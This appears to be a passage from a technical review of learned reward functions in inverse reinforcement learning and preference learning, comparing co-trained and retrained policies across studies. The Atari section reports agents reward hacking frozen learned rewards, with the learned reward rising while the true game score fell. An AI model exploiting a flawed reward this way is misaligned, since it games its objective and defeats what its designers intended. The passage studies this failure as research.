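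The junction example from earlier sections shows that this doesn't guarantee a reusable reward. Suppose the expert takes the main road 80% of the time, there is no entropy bonus, and L is the squared difference between the policy's main-road probability and 0.8. The reward gap rises while the policy is below 80% and falls while it is above. The policy can settle at 80% only if the gap is zero, and a new policy can't learn anything from a reward with no gap. As before, the problem arises only because the expert mixes actions.

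In the experiments, an agent or a robot had to reach a target. In the simplest task, a point had to move to the centre of a plane within five steps, and the four demonstrations formed an X. Szot and colleagues trained each reward for 5 million environment steps, then trained new policies for another 5 million, either from the original starting area or from one that didn't overlap with it. The table shows the squared distance to the goal at the end of an episode, averaged over three seeds.

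| Method | Co-trained | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | None | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning, an early method for learning neural-network rewards, had the best co-trained policy but by far the worst retraining result.

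AIRL's failure on new starts had a different cause, mostly a lack of training time. Its reward peaked close to the goal, but it was high along the X and uniformly low everywhere else, so a policy that started between the arms had little to guide it. After 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the new policy reached 0.08. BC-IRL's reward rose steadily towards the goal from every direction, and the new policy needed fewer than 5 million steps. The AIRL average for new starts (0.53 ± 0.78) is also very uncertain because it comes from only three seeds.

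On a harder task, a Fetch robot arm had to move its hand to within 10 cm of a target. The targets in the 100 demonstrations came from a cube with 20 cm sides. New policies trained and tested on targets from that cube succeeded in 100% of attempts with BC-IRL's reward and 96% with AIRL's. When Szot and colleagues enlarged the cube's sides to 55 cm, so that only about 5% of targets fell within the original cube, the success rates were 76% with BC-IRL's reward and 34% with AIRL's.

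On the larger cube, without further training, BC-IRL's co-trained policy succeeded in 48% of attempts and AIRL's in 38%. Training a new policy with the frozen reward therefore beat reusing the old one for BC-IRL, but did not for AIRL. With a 40 cm cube, retraining was better for both methods. The policy retrained with AIRL's reward succeeded in 94% of attempts, compared with 57% for its co-trained policy.

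BC-IRL requires a policy update that is differentiable with respect to the reward, which rules out SAC. The tasks are also short, and distance to the target makes up nearly the whole reward. The results show that a better-shaped reward can make retraining much faster, but locomotion tasks are a harder test.

### Retraining failures in EvIL

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested retraining on running robots and found that it consistently failed. Each learner had 100 expert trajectories, so a shortage of demonstrations probably doesn't explain the failure. The expert had trained for 50 million steps with PPO, and the learners also trained with PPO. The reward came from GAIL-style discriminators that received only states, which the researchers stabilised with a gradient penalty and falling learning rates.

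The schedule alternated small reward and policy updates. Each round collected 10 steps from each of 2,048 parallel copies of the environment and made one policy update. The 2,441 rounds added up to about 50 million environment steps, and the reward changed throughout.

Over five seeds, new policies trained on the final reward had negative returns on Ant. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they improved at first and then levelled off below the expert. The demonstrations came from these same environments, so changed dynamics can't explain the failure.

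Sapora and colleagues suggest that the policies that plateau may be stuck in local optima and might never converge, however long they trained. This differs from AIRL's slow start in the point task. But ground-truth return would also plateau if the policy had fully optimised a wrong reward. Comparing the retrained and co-trained policies' returns on the learned reward would help to distinguish the two explanations.

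There is some evidence that the rewards themselves were poor. Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards in states the learner visited. It was −0.02 with one learner and one discriminator, and 0.14 with five of each. Larger reward networks didn't help, so a lack of capacity was probably not the cause. Their proposed remedies, which include occasionally resetting the policy during reward learning, raised the correlation to 0.67.

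Correlation with the true reward is an imperfect measure because shaping can change it without changing the best policy. A reward could in principle have no correlation with the true one and still be perfect for retraining. In these experiments, retraining failed when correlation was low, and the remedies improved both, so a problem with the reward seems a more likely cause than bad luck in optimisation alone.

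These failures are compatible with f-IRL's success, because f-IRL used a different optimiser and kept a separate reward network instead of using a GAIL-style discriminator as the reward. Both training loops continued from the old policy, so doing that doesn't always make a reward unusable for retraining.

### The 2026 trust-region comparison

Diwan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of co-trained and retrained policies when they tested TRIRL, their trust-region method, against AIRL and NEAR. A PPO expert policy provided 30 demonstrations per task. After reward learning, the researchers froze the reward network and used it to train new PPO policies with new seeds.

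The scores are normalised so that the expert gets 1. The figures after ± are the spread across seeds.

| Task | TRIRL, co-trained | TRIRL, retrained | AIRL, co-trained | AIRL, retrained | NEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point Maze | 1.03 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.12 | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.09 |
| Ant | 0.91 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.59 ± 0.25 | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 0.46 ± 0.29 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.70 ± 0.24 | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.08 ± 0.28 | 0.09 ± 0.28 |
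| Hopper | 0.49 ± 0.16 | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |

NEAR has one score per task because it learns its reward before policy training.

On Hopper, AIRL's co-trained policy scored higher than TRIRL's (0.68 against 0.49), but the policy retrained on AIRL's frozen reward scored lower (0.12 against 0.36). Someone who compared only the co-trained policies would have chosen the method whose reward was worse for retraining. Diwan and colleagues write that TRIRL had the best training performance in this comparison, which is true for the other three tasks but not for Hopper.

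When a new policy was trained on its frozen reward, AIRL lost about four-fifths of its score on all three robots. NEAR, which uses a fixed reward, scored lower than co-trained AIRL on every task, but it scored higher than retrained AIRL on Ant and Hopper and about the same on Half Cheetah.

TRIRL's score also fell on every task, by amounts ranging from 5% in the maze to 31% on Ant. In theory, a new policy trained to the optimum of the final reward should match the co-trained one. But the practical algorithm approximates both the reward and the policy, and PPO may also fail to find the optimum from a random start. The scores don't show how much each of these contributed to the drop.

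### Retraining after the dynamics change

Diwan and colleagues also trained new policies on the frozen rewards in changed environments. They flipped the maze, used the disabled ant, and tested Half Cheetah in a headwind of 5 metres per second and under Martian gravity.

| Changed environment | TRIRL | AIRL | NEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped maze | 0.96 ± 0.001 | 0.06 ± 0.64 | 0.29 ± 0.13 |
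| Disabled ant | 0.89 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.25 | 0.33 ± 0.18 |
| Half Cheetah, headwind | 0.63 ± 0.29 | 0.16 ± 0.25 | 0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Half Cheetah, Martian gravity | 0.30 ± 0.13 | −0.10 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.12 |

TRIRL had the highest score in every environment, though under Martian gravity its score was less than a third of the expert's. Oddly, both TRIRL and AIRL scored higher on the disabled ant than when retrained on the intact one (0.89 against 0.63 for TRIRL and 0.42 against 0.10 for AIRL). Easier normalisation doesn't explain this, because TRIRL's scores convert to raw returns of roughly 3,900 for the disabled ant and 3,400 for the intact one.

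A reward that can be used to train a disabled ant to run must contain useful information about running, so the low scores on the intact ant may be partly due to poor optimisation. The intact ant may also be able to move in a way that scores well on the learned reward but isn't good running, while the disabled ant can't move that way. Scoring both policies on the frozen reward could distinguish between these explanations.

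### Features, tuning and seeds

In this comparison, Diwan and colleagues used a variant of TRIRL whose reward is a weighted sum of learned features, which lets a designer build in knowledge of the task. For a walking humanoid, they suggest starting from its speed, its torso height and a penalty on its actions. They report that such features can greatly improve the learned reward. The rival methods lacked this advantage, so some of TRIRL's lead in retraining and transfer may come from the features instead of the trust region.

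However, the features seem to have made imitation harder. The main version of TRIRL, which doesn't use them, had co-trained scores of 0.81 on Hopper and 1.05 on Half Cheetah, compared with 0.49 and 0.83 for the feature-based version. AIRL's co-trained policy on Hopper was better than the feature-based version's, which doesn't show that it was better than the main version's. The retraining comparison doesn't include the main version, so we don't know whether its reward would have worked as well for retraining.

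NEAR needs more data than the other methods, so its low scores with 30 demonstrations are weak evidence against fixed rewards.

The researchers tuned each method separately for each task, which is fairer than using the same settings for every task. But the settings that produce the best co-trained policy may not produce the best reward. The researchers also made every method learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, so that an accidental preference for long or short episodes would not distort the scores.

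Diwan and colleagues report that only a fraction of the AIRL and NEAR runs reached any meaningful performance, so an average of 0.10 may combine a few decent policies with many useless ones. They used 20 seeds in their main experiments. If the retraining test also used 20 and the ± figures are standard deviations, TRIRL's lead of 0.24 over AIRL in retraining on Hopper is about six standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If the ± figures are already standard errors, the lead is only about 1.4 standard errors. TRIRL's own loss on Half Cheetah, from 0.83 to 0.70, is less than two standard errors in either case.

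Differences between studies are even larger. The next table shows the co-trained scores that different studies obtained for the same two methods, as approximate fractions of the expert's return.

| Method and study | Demonstrations | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIRL, Fu and colleagues | 50 | Not tested | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| AIRL, Ni and colleagues | 1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
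| AIRL, Chen and colleagues | 1 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| AIRL, Diwan and colleagues | 30 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| f-IRL, Ni and colleagues | 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, Chen and colleagues | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Some of this variation has obvious causes, such as different simulators, experts and numbers of demonstrations. The difference between the two f-IRL rows is harder to explain. The score on Hopper fell from 0.93 to 0.10, even though Chen and colleagues used the same demonstrations as Ni and colleagues and kept the original settings, apart from standardising batch sizes and the number of training steps.

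f-IRL's retraining score of 0.93 on Hopper and TRIRL's 0.36 therefore do not show that f-IRL learns better rewards. The drop from co-trained to retrained performance within a single study is more informative, because the task, expert and implementation stay the same, but it still depends on how long the new policy trains and with which optimiser.

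## Experiments that reset or pretrain the policy during reward learning

Sapora and colleagues found that new policies failed on GAIL-style rewards, and suspected that the discriminator's training data was the cause. A policy that continues from round to round soon stops making beginners' mistakes, so the discriminator gets fewer and fewer examples of them. Occasionally resetting the policy brings those mistakes back into the data. Starting from a clone of the expert makes them scarcer, because a good clone makes few of them even at the start.

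### What the discriminator forgets

Suppose a simulated walking robot falls constantly in the first 100 rounds of training and hardly ever in the remaining 2,341. In the usual loop, each discriminator update compares the expert's data with the latest policy's, so after round 100 the training data contain almost no falls. The discriminator's weights keep changing to separate the expert from an improving policy. Those changes also affect its output for a falling robot, and with almost no new data on falls to correct that output, the final reward for falling could be almost anything.

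A new policy will make mistakes that the co-trained policy no longer makes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which applies adversarial training to language models, lists discriminator forgetting as a common failure.

### Three changes to the loop

Sapora and colleagues' modified loop, IRL++, keeps a buffer of every past policy's trajectories and trains the discriminator on all of them. In the example, the 100 clumsy rounds still make up 4% of the data at the end, but the latest policy supplies only 0.04%, so the discriminator may respond slowly to new mistakes. *Right in the Right Way* avoids this by drawing half of the policy's samples from recent output and half at random from all output so far. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains its discriminator on past samples and updates it several times for each policy update.

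The second change is to train five policies and five discriminators in parallel. Each policy supplies data for one discriminator, and the reward is the average of all five outputs. If only one discriminator mistakenly gives an unvisited state a very high score, averaging cuts the error to a fifth. The five policies also make different mistakes, so together they cover more states.

IRL++ occasionally replaces a policy with a newly initialised one, and the probability of a reset falls linearly over the run. Sapora and colleagues worry that a policy may settle early on one way of moving and that the discriminator will then overfit to the states that policy visits. They describe the schedule as a gradual move from dual to primal training. The comparison is loose, because even after a reset the policy makes only one update per reward update instead of training to convergence.

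Resetting the policy provides data that the buffer lacks. The poor trajectories in the buffer come from policies trained on early rewards, whereas a newly reset policy shows what behavior the current reward produces when training starts over. In the earlier example, suppose the closed bridge's reward has gradually risen since the policy last crossed it. The buffer still holds some old crossings, but a reset policy would cross the bridge repeatedly, giving the discriminator much new evidence against crossing it.

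### How much the resets contribute

An ablation on the Ant robot separates the effects of the changes. The scores are correlations between the learned and true rewards. The full version also includes a penalty on large weights in the reward network.

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original loop | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Original loop plus buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Original loop plus resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
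| Full IRL++ | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full IRL++ without buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full IRL++ without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With five learners, resets alone produce nearly all of the improvement, and the remaining difference of 0.04 is only about 1.3 standard errors. Removing the resets from the full version lowers the result by 0.42, while removing the buffer lowers it by 0.10. The effects aren't additive. Without resets, the buffer alone reaches 0.43, but adding the weight penalty lowers this to 0.25, and it isn't clear why.

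The correlations are also computed on the states that each learner visited, so the states differ between versions. A learner that visits more varied states may have a higher correlation even if the reward is the same. Resets are rare by the end of a run, so the difference in states could explain some of the gain but probably not most of it.

The retraining results support the same conclusion. Given enough training, new policies using IRL++ rewards did much better than those using rewards from the original loop, but they learned slowly on Walker and Ant.

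### Evolving a shaping term

The second stage of EvIL freezes the IRL++ reward and adds potential-based shaping, with the aim of speeding up this learning. In theory, the ideal potential is the optimal policy's value function, much as in AIRL, but a value network is probably accurate only in the states that a good policy visits. When Sapora and colleagues used the expert's value network as the potential, it helped on Ant but slowed learning on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid.

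They therefore search directly for a potential that makes training faster. Let θ be the parameters of the potential network. In each generation, the algorithm makes 64 copies of the network and adds random noise εᵢ, scaled by σ, to the parameters of each. It trains a new policy with each copy and computes Aᵢ, the area under the policy's learning curve. The area is larger if the return rises early. The parameters then move towards the noise that produced large areas:

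θ ← θ + (α / 64σ) · Σᵢ Aᵢεᵢ,

where α is a step size. The search needs no ground-truth reward, because the learning curve uses the learned one. The shaping terms also add up to zero over an episode, so a potential can't raise the score just by handing out bonuses.

After 300 generations, new policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant, they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the original loop's reward. Evolved shaping also sped up learning from the ground-truth reward, so it can help outside inverse reinforcement learning too.

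Sapora and colleagues ran two transfer tests on Hopper, Walker and Ant. One replaced 5% of the policy's actions with random ones, and the other varied the robots' limb lengths and joint ranges, with ten variants of each robot. EvIL beat behaviour cloning and unshaped IRL++ in both tests. With random actions, shaping improved final performance as well as speed. Since shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the policies trained without it had presumably not found the best behaviour for their reward.

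The search is extremely expensive. It takes 64 × 300 = 19,200 training runs, and for Hopper and Walker each run covers the first 20% of normal training, which makes 3,840 full runs. If a full run takes 50 million steps, as the expert's did, the total is 192 billion steps. A physical robot that acts 20 times a second would need about 300 years. If every step cost the same, the search would pay for itself only after 3,840 later training runs, even if shaping made those runs free. (The paper's table of settings gives 600 generations, which would double these figures.)

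Sapora and colleagues agree that in the real world EvIL would probably use more environment steps than it saves. They recommend it when a cheap and reasonably accurate simulator is available, as in autonomous driving, so that simulated steps can replace real ones. The transfer results are encouraging for this use, but those tests also took place in simulation.

### Resets when the reward never changes

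Another argument for resets doesn't involve the discriminator. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed that agents trained on ordinary, unchanging rewards can overfit to their earliest experience and then fail to learn from better data.

In one experiment, a SAC agent collected 100 data points on a four-legged running task, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps. Another experiment tested whether bad data caused this kind of failure. A SAC agent that made nine updates per environment step performed poorly, but a new agent with the same settings quickly approached the best possible performance when it started with the first agent's stored data. The data were therefore good enough, but the first agent's networks couldn't learn from them.

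The remedy was to reset all or part of the agent's networks at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer, which stores past experience for further training. Nikishin and colleagues tested it with three algorithms. The scores below are averages over the middle half of runs, with the best settings for each version. The Atari scores are on a different scale.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Part they reset | Without resets | With resets |
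| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | Robot control from state measurements | All networks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Robot control from images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |
| SPR | Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |

Performance recovered quickly after a reset, within a few thousand steps on one running task, because the new networks could train on all the data the old ones had collected. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's replay buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

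Resets helped most when the agent reused its data heavily. They raised SAC's score from 301 to 651 with 32 updates per environment step, but lowered it from 500 to 401 with one update per step.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a policy that overfits to early data also overfits to early rewards, which are often poor, and this is a second reason to reset it. But IRL++ trains its policies with PPO, which learns only from new data, and uses its buffer only to train the discriminator. A reset policy therefore has to collect experience again, so it is likely to recover more slowly than in the SAC experiments. A SAC learner could keep its old transitions and recalculate their rewards with the latest discriminator.

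### Later evidence on resets

In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025) tested resets with PPO on Ant. Ordinary PPO reached a moderate return and then declined, and performance collapsed after each ordinary reset. Their method, AltNet, scored nearly twice as high as PPO. It uses two networks, one that acts and another that learns from its experience. At regular intervals, AltNet resets the acting network and swaps the two networks' roles, so a reset network gets some training before it acts again.

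This is useful on a real robot, where a sudden drop in performance can be dangerous. It would be less useful for improving a learned reward, because a newly reset policy that never acts gives the discriminator no new states reached through unskilled behavior. In IRL++, resets are valuable partly because performance drops.

The evidence on when to reset is mixed. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three robot tasks with noisy sensors and actuators. They found that plasticity, a network's ability to fit new data, fell most at the start of training. With regular resets, the drop after each reset became smaller. This favours frequent early resets and fewer later ones, as in IRL++. However, performance declined when Maheshwari and colleagues stopped AltNet's resets after 400,000 of a million steps. Both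 studies used fixed rewards.

Resets didn't help on the easiest of Bordne and Biedenkapp's three tasks. Across the three tasks, the advantage of resets over plain SAC grew with sensor noise. Adding layer normalisation, a common way to stabilise networks, made resets less effective at every noise level. In one of the hardest settings, plain SAC failed mainly because its value estimates grew out of control, rather than because it gradually lost plasticity.

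*Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) calls resets drastic and wasteful, and uses normalisation instead. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) argues that resets don't fully remove primacy bias, because old data still dominate the replay buffer afterwards. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, link the loss of plasticity in PPO to how widely the policy varies its actions, but write that the causal mechanisms remain unclear.

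### Starting from a cloned policy

Several studies have found that pretraining the policy with behaviour cloning barely helps adversarial training, because the cloned policy deteriorates as soon as adversarial training begins. Such pretraining may appeal to someone who cares mainly about the policy, since it is meant to skip the early phase when the policy performs poorly, and behaviour cloning needs no interaction with the environment.

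In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) blame the reward, which still starts out random. Suppose a cloned policy takes the main road at the junction 80% of the time, as the expert does, and the random reward is 1 higher for the side street. A single policy update with step size 0.5 multiplies the odds of taking the main road by e^−0.5, which lowers the probability to 71%.

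Their analysis bounds how far the average policy over K rounds falls short of the expert. One term in the bound is the reward error,

[(J(π_E,r*) − J(π₁,r*)) − (J(π_E,r₁) − J(π₁,r₁))] / K,

where r* is the true reward, and r₁ and π₁ are the initial reward and policy. It measures how badly the initial reward misjudges the expert's lead over the initial policy. Cloning reduces a separate term for the distance between the two policies, but r₁ can still be badly wrong.

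The remedy, CoPT-AIL, sets the initial reward to log π_BC(a|s), where π_BC is the cloned policy. If the cloned policy matches the expert, this initial reward equals the true reward plus a shaping term, as in AIRL, and the shaping term cancels out of the reward error. One round of behaviour cloning therefore provides both the initial policy and the initial reward.

### What the theorem promises

With N demonstrations, S states, A actions and episodes of T steps, Xu and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most on the order of

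C·S·A·T²/(K·N) + √(S·A·T²/N) + √(S·A·T⁴/(K·N)),

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the reward error after pretraining. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the cloned policy visits a state to how often the expert does. It can be huge if the clone drifts into places the expert rarely goes.

This bound is tighter than an earlier one for adversarial training without pretraining if N is at least about C·T·√(S·A/K). In a task with 100 states, four actions, 50 steps and 10,000 rounds, that threshold is 10C demonstrations. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall can't exceed 50, and the second term alone is larger than 50 unless N exceeds 400. We therefore can't learn much about tasks with few demonstrations by comparing the bounds.

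The initial reward also matters little in theory. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues analyse, each round computes the best reward against the current policy from scratch, so r₁ affects only one policy update. Their practical algorithm changes the reward by small gradient steps, so a bad initial reward affects training for much longer. Pretraining may therefore help more in practice than the theorem suggests. The proof covers only tasks with finite numbers of states and actions, not neural networks.

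### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks, with 10 or 20 expert trajectories and three seeds per task. It learned at least as fast as six other imitation methods on every task. On four of them, including Hopper Hop and Finger Spin, it came close to the expert's performance with much less interaction.

The paper's ablation supports its main claim. With only the policy pretrained, learning was about as fast as with no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining both the policy and the reward made learning faster and more stable. The ablation didn't test a pretrained reward with a random policy, so we don't know how much the cloned policy contributes once the reward is good.

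A direct measurement of the reward error is less convincing. On Walker Stand, pretraining reduced the error per step from 57 to 1.5, but the benchmark's reward is at most 1 per step, so the error of 57 mostly reflects the large outputs of the random network. A reward of zero everywhere would have an error of at most 1, which is smaller than CoPT-AIL's error on five of the six tasks measured, but the policy could learn nothing from it. On Cartpole Swingup, pretraining increased the size of the error from 2.7 to 10.8, although this was one of the tasks on which CoPT-AIL learned much faster than competing methods.

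Adversarial training didn't seem to undo the pretraining. The reward gradients for cloning and for adversarial training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 throughout (1 means identical directions).

All of these results concern policies trained alongside the reward. Xu and colleagues didn't freeze the final reward and train a new policy on it, and there is reason to expect that such a policy would do poorly. Their reward updates use only the latest policy's trajectories, and a policy that starts as a clone may never make the early mistakes that IRL++ deliberately brings back, so the updates may not penalize them. The initial reward doesn't reliably penalize them either, because it is based on the cloned policy's probabilities, which are reliable only near the expert's states.

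Another way to protect a cloned policy is to limit how fast it can change. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) clips the policy's gradients and lowers its learning rate during the adversarial stage. This limits how much a bad reward can harm the policy in each update, but it doesn't improve the reward.

Too much pretraining can also leave a policy hard to improve. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then continued with reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the longer-trained model was slightly more accurate on a mathematics test (15.8% against 15.2%), but its output was much less varied (entropy of 0.024 against 0.184), and it then gained much less from reinforcement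 learning. After a partial reset, reinforcement learning improved the over-trained models again. The reset averages the model's weights with those from before pretraining and restores the original weights of the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence.

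## Experiments with rewards learned from human preferences

Many tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. It is hard to demonstrate a backflip by controlling a one-legged robot's joints, but most people can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated Hopper robot to do repeated backflips from 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour. As with learning from demonstrations, learning from comparisons requires deciding when to update the reward and where to start the policy.

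### From comparisons to a reward

The usual model of the person's choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each clip σ a score R(σ), the sum of the rewards r(s,a) over its steps, and assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)).

The probability that a person picks one clip over another depends only on the difference between their scores, as with Elo ratings in chess. If a clip of a car taking the main road scores ln 4 more than a clip of it taking the side street, people should pick the main road 80% of the time. The formula is the same as for the expert with an entropy bonus at the junction, except that here a viewer chooses between clips. Ordinary supervised learning fits the reward network by making the recorded choices as likely as possible.

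Unlike a GAIL-style reward, a reward learned from preferences has no built-in reason to become useless at the end of training. When the score gap is ln 4, a vote for the main road raises the gap in proportion to 0.2, the probability the model gave to the other answer, and a vote for the side street lowers it in proportion to 0.8. If people vote 80/20 for the main road, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), whichever policy drove the car. GAIL's reward gap would instead shrink to zero as the policy caught up with the expert.

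Comparisons also remove some of the ambiguity in demonstrations. Ignoring discounting, a shaping term adds Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) to a clip's score. Two clips usually start and end in different states, so the term changes the predicted choices, and enough comparisons can reveal it. Comparisons can't detect a constant added to every step if all clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, mainly because the endings gave away information about the goal, but this also prevents the constant from changing which policy is best.

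However, a comparison contains little information, at most about one bit if ties are rare. People can also only compare clips that exist, so the policy still determines which states the reward network gets data on. States absent from the data therefore remain a problem, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

### Comparisons at the start or throughout training

In Christiano and colleagues' method, a policy trains on the current reward while people compare clips of its behaviour and the reward network is fitted to all the comparisons so far. The policy keeps training whenever the reward changes. On the robot tasks, the researchers had to adjust the entropy bonus, because a policy that is updated only in small steps may explore too little once its reward has changed.

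On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the ground-truth reward. The researchers then tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated labels that always favoured the clip with the higher ground-truth reward, and the agent performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few wins.

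Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during policy training. This is reasonable for rewards learned from clips of the policy early in training, but the experiment changed both when the reward was fitted and which clips it was fitted to. A reward fitted to comparisons from the whole run and then frozen might do much better.

### Freezing the reward on nine Atari games

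In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent to imitate human demonstrations, then trained it on a reward that they updated with up to 6,800 comparisons. Afterwards they froze the reward from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the co-trained ones in any of the nine games, although it had a finished reward from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games the learned reward kept rising while the real score fell sharply, so the optimiser was working but the reward was wrong. During joint training, such an exploit shows up in new clips, a labeller marks it down, and the next reward update removes the incentive. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the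 real score during joint training, but found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards.

The failures are more convincing because choosing the best run should have favoured the frozen rewards. They also show that a learned reward can pass a common check, agreement with the true reward, and still fail to train a new agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward learned from simulated labels agreed well with the game score when the policy that had trained with it was playing. A new agent could play differently, and it failed when trained on the same reward.

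Human labellers also complicated the experiments because they tend to shape rewards without being asked to. This sometimes helped in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Labellers of the driving game Enduro rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the real score. In Ibarz and colleagues' study, labellers favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

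### A better policy and a worse reward

The Atari test took up half a page of its paper and did not examine why retraining fails. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this on HalfCheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They varied the co-trained policy's total training during reward learning from 1 million to 8 million environment steps. Every run used 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds, so the policy trained for 20,000 steps between rounds with the smallest budget and 160,000 with the largest.

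For each budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. With 50 retraining runs per budget, no single unlucky run could determine the result. The new policies used SAC with the same settings as the co-trained ones.

Larger budgets produced better co-trained policies but worse retrained ones. In the theory of full re-solves, training the policy longer between reward updates makes the updates more accurate. That theory applies to demonstrations, where the reward's gradient depends on having an optimal policy, so it doesn't conflict with this result. Preference updates depend on informative clips rather than an optimal policy, and a policy that has already mastered the task may supply clips that are very similar to each other.

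McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips are the cause, because in an example data set from the 8-million-step budget they were concentrated at high ground-truth rewards, whereas those from the 1-million-step budget covered the range more evenly. If the policy takes 500,000 steps to learn to run well, half of the 2,000 comparisons come from before that point with the smaller budget, but only about 125 do with the larger one. The network may then fit the differences between good runs and guide an untrained policy poorly.

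### Testing the data-coverage explanation

If poor data coverage makes larger budgets harmful, they should do less harm where even a good policy's data cover most of what matters. McKinney and colleagues repeated the experiment in a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and earns 10 for reaching another. As the budget grew, retraining performance rose and then levelled off, with no significant decline. The new policies did slightly better than the co-trained ones.

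This result fits the explanation only loosely. The learned rewards drifted further from the true one after 400,000 steps, according to a distance measure that ignores shaping and scale. So more training seems to have damaged the reward, as the explanation predicts, but not in places that changed which policy was best. The settings for the grid tasks also reserve a tenth of the comparisons for clips from initial random behaviour, and a few hundred such comparisons provide a lot of information about a world of 100 cells.

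The retraining method also differed. In the grid, the researchers calculated the best policy for the frozen reward directly, with a small entropy bonus, so the result didn't depend on whether an untrained policy could have learned from that reward. On HalfCheetah, SAC had to learn starting from a random policy. The budget effect could therefore come from rewards that score good running correctly but leave an untrained policy stuck. Calculating the best policy directly would not reveal that problem.

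In another grid world, poor coverage caused a different kind of failure. A wall with a narrow gap divides the 20 × 20 grid into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns its reward by staying inside. Co-trained policies mostly stayed inside, so few clips showed the outside room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than their co-trained counterparts, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The networks sometimes wrongly gave a high reward to an outside cell, and the best policy for that reward went there.

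When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, the co-trained policies hardly changed, but every new policy in the 20 runs did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. As in IRL++, averaging cuts one network's error to a fifth, so a mistaken reward of 30 for an outside cell becomes 6, which is less than the 10 available inside.

The ensemble result supports the coverage explanation but shows that chance also played a role. Averaging made the networks' guesses less extreme where data was missing, and that was enough even though the gap in the data remained. The missing data therefore made the failures possible, while chance differences between networks determined which runs failed. An ensemble would help much less if all its members made the same mistake. For example, if all five networks had learned to reward high speed limits, their average would still send the car to the closed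 bridge.

One could test the explanation directly on HalfCheetah by keeping the 8-million-step budget and taking more clips from the early rounds. If performance after retraining then recovered, coverage would be the likely cause.

### Rewards that survived retraining

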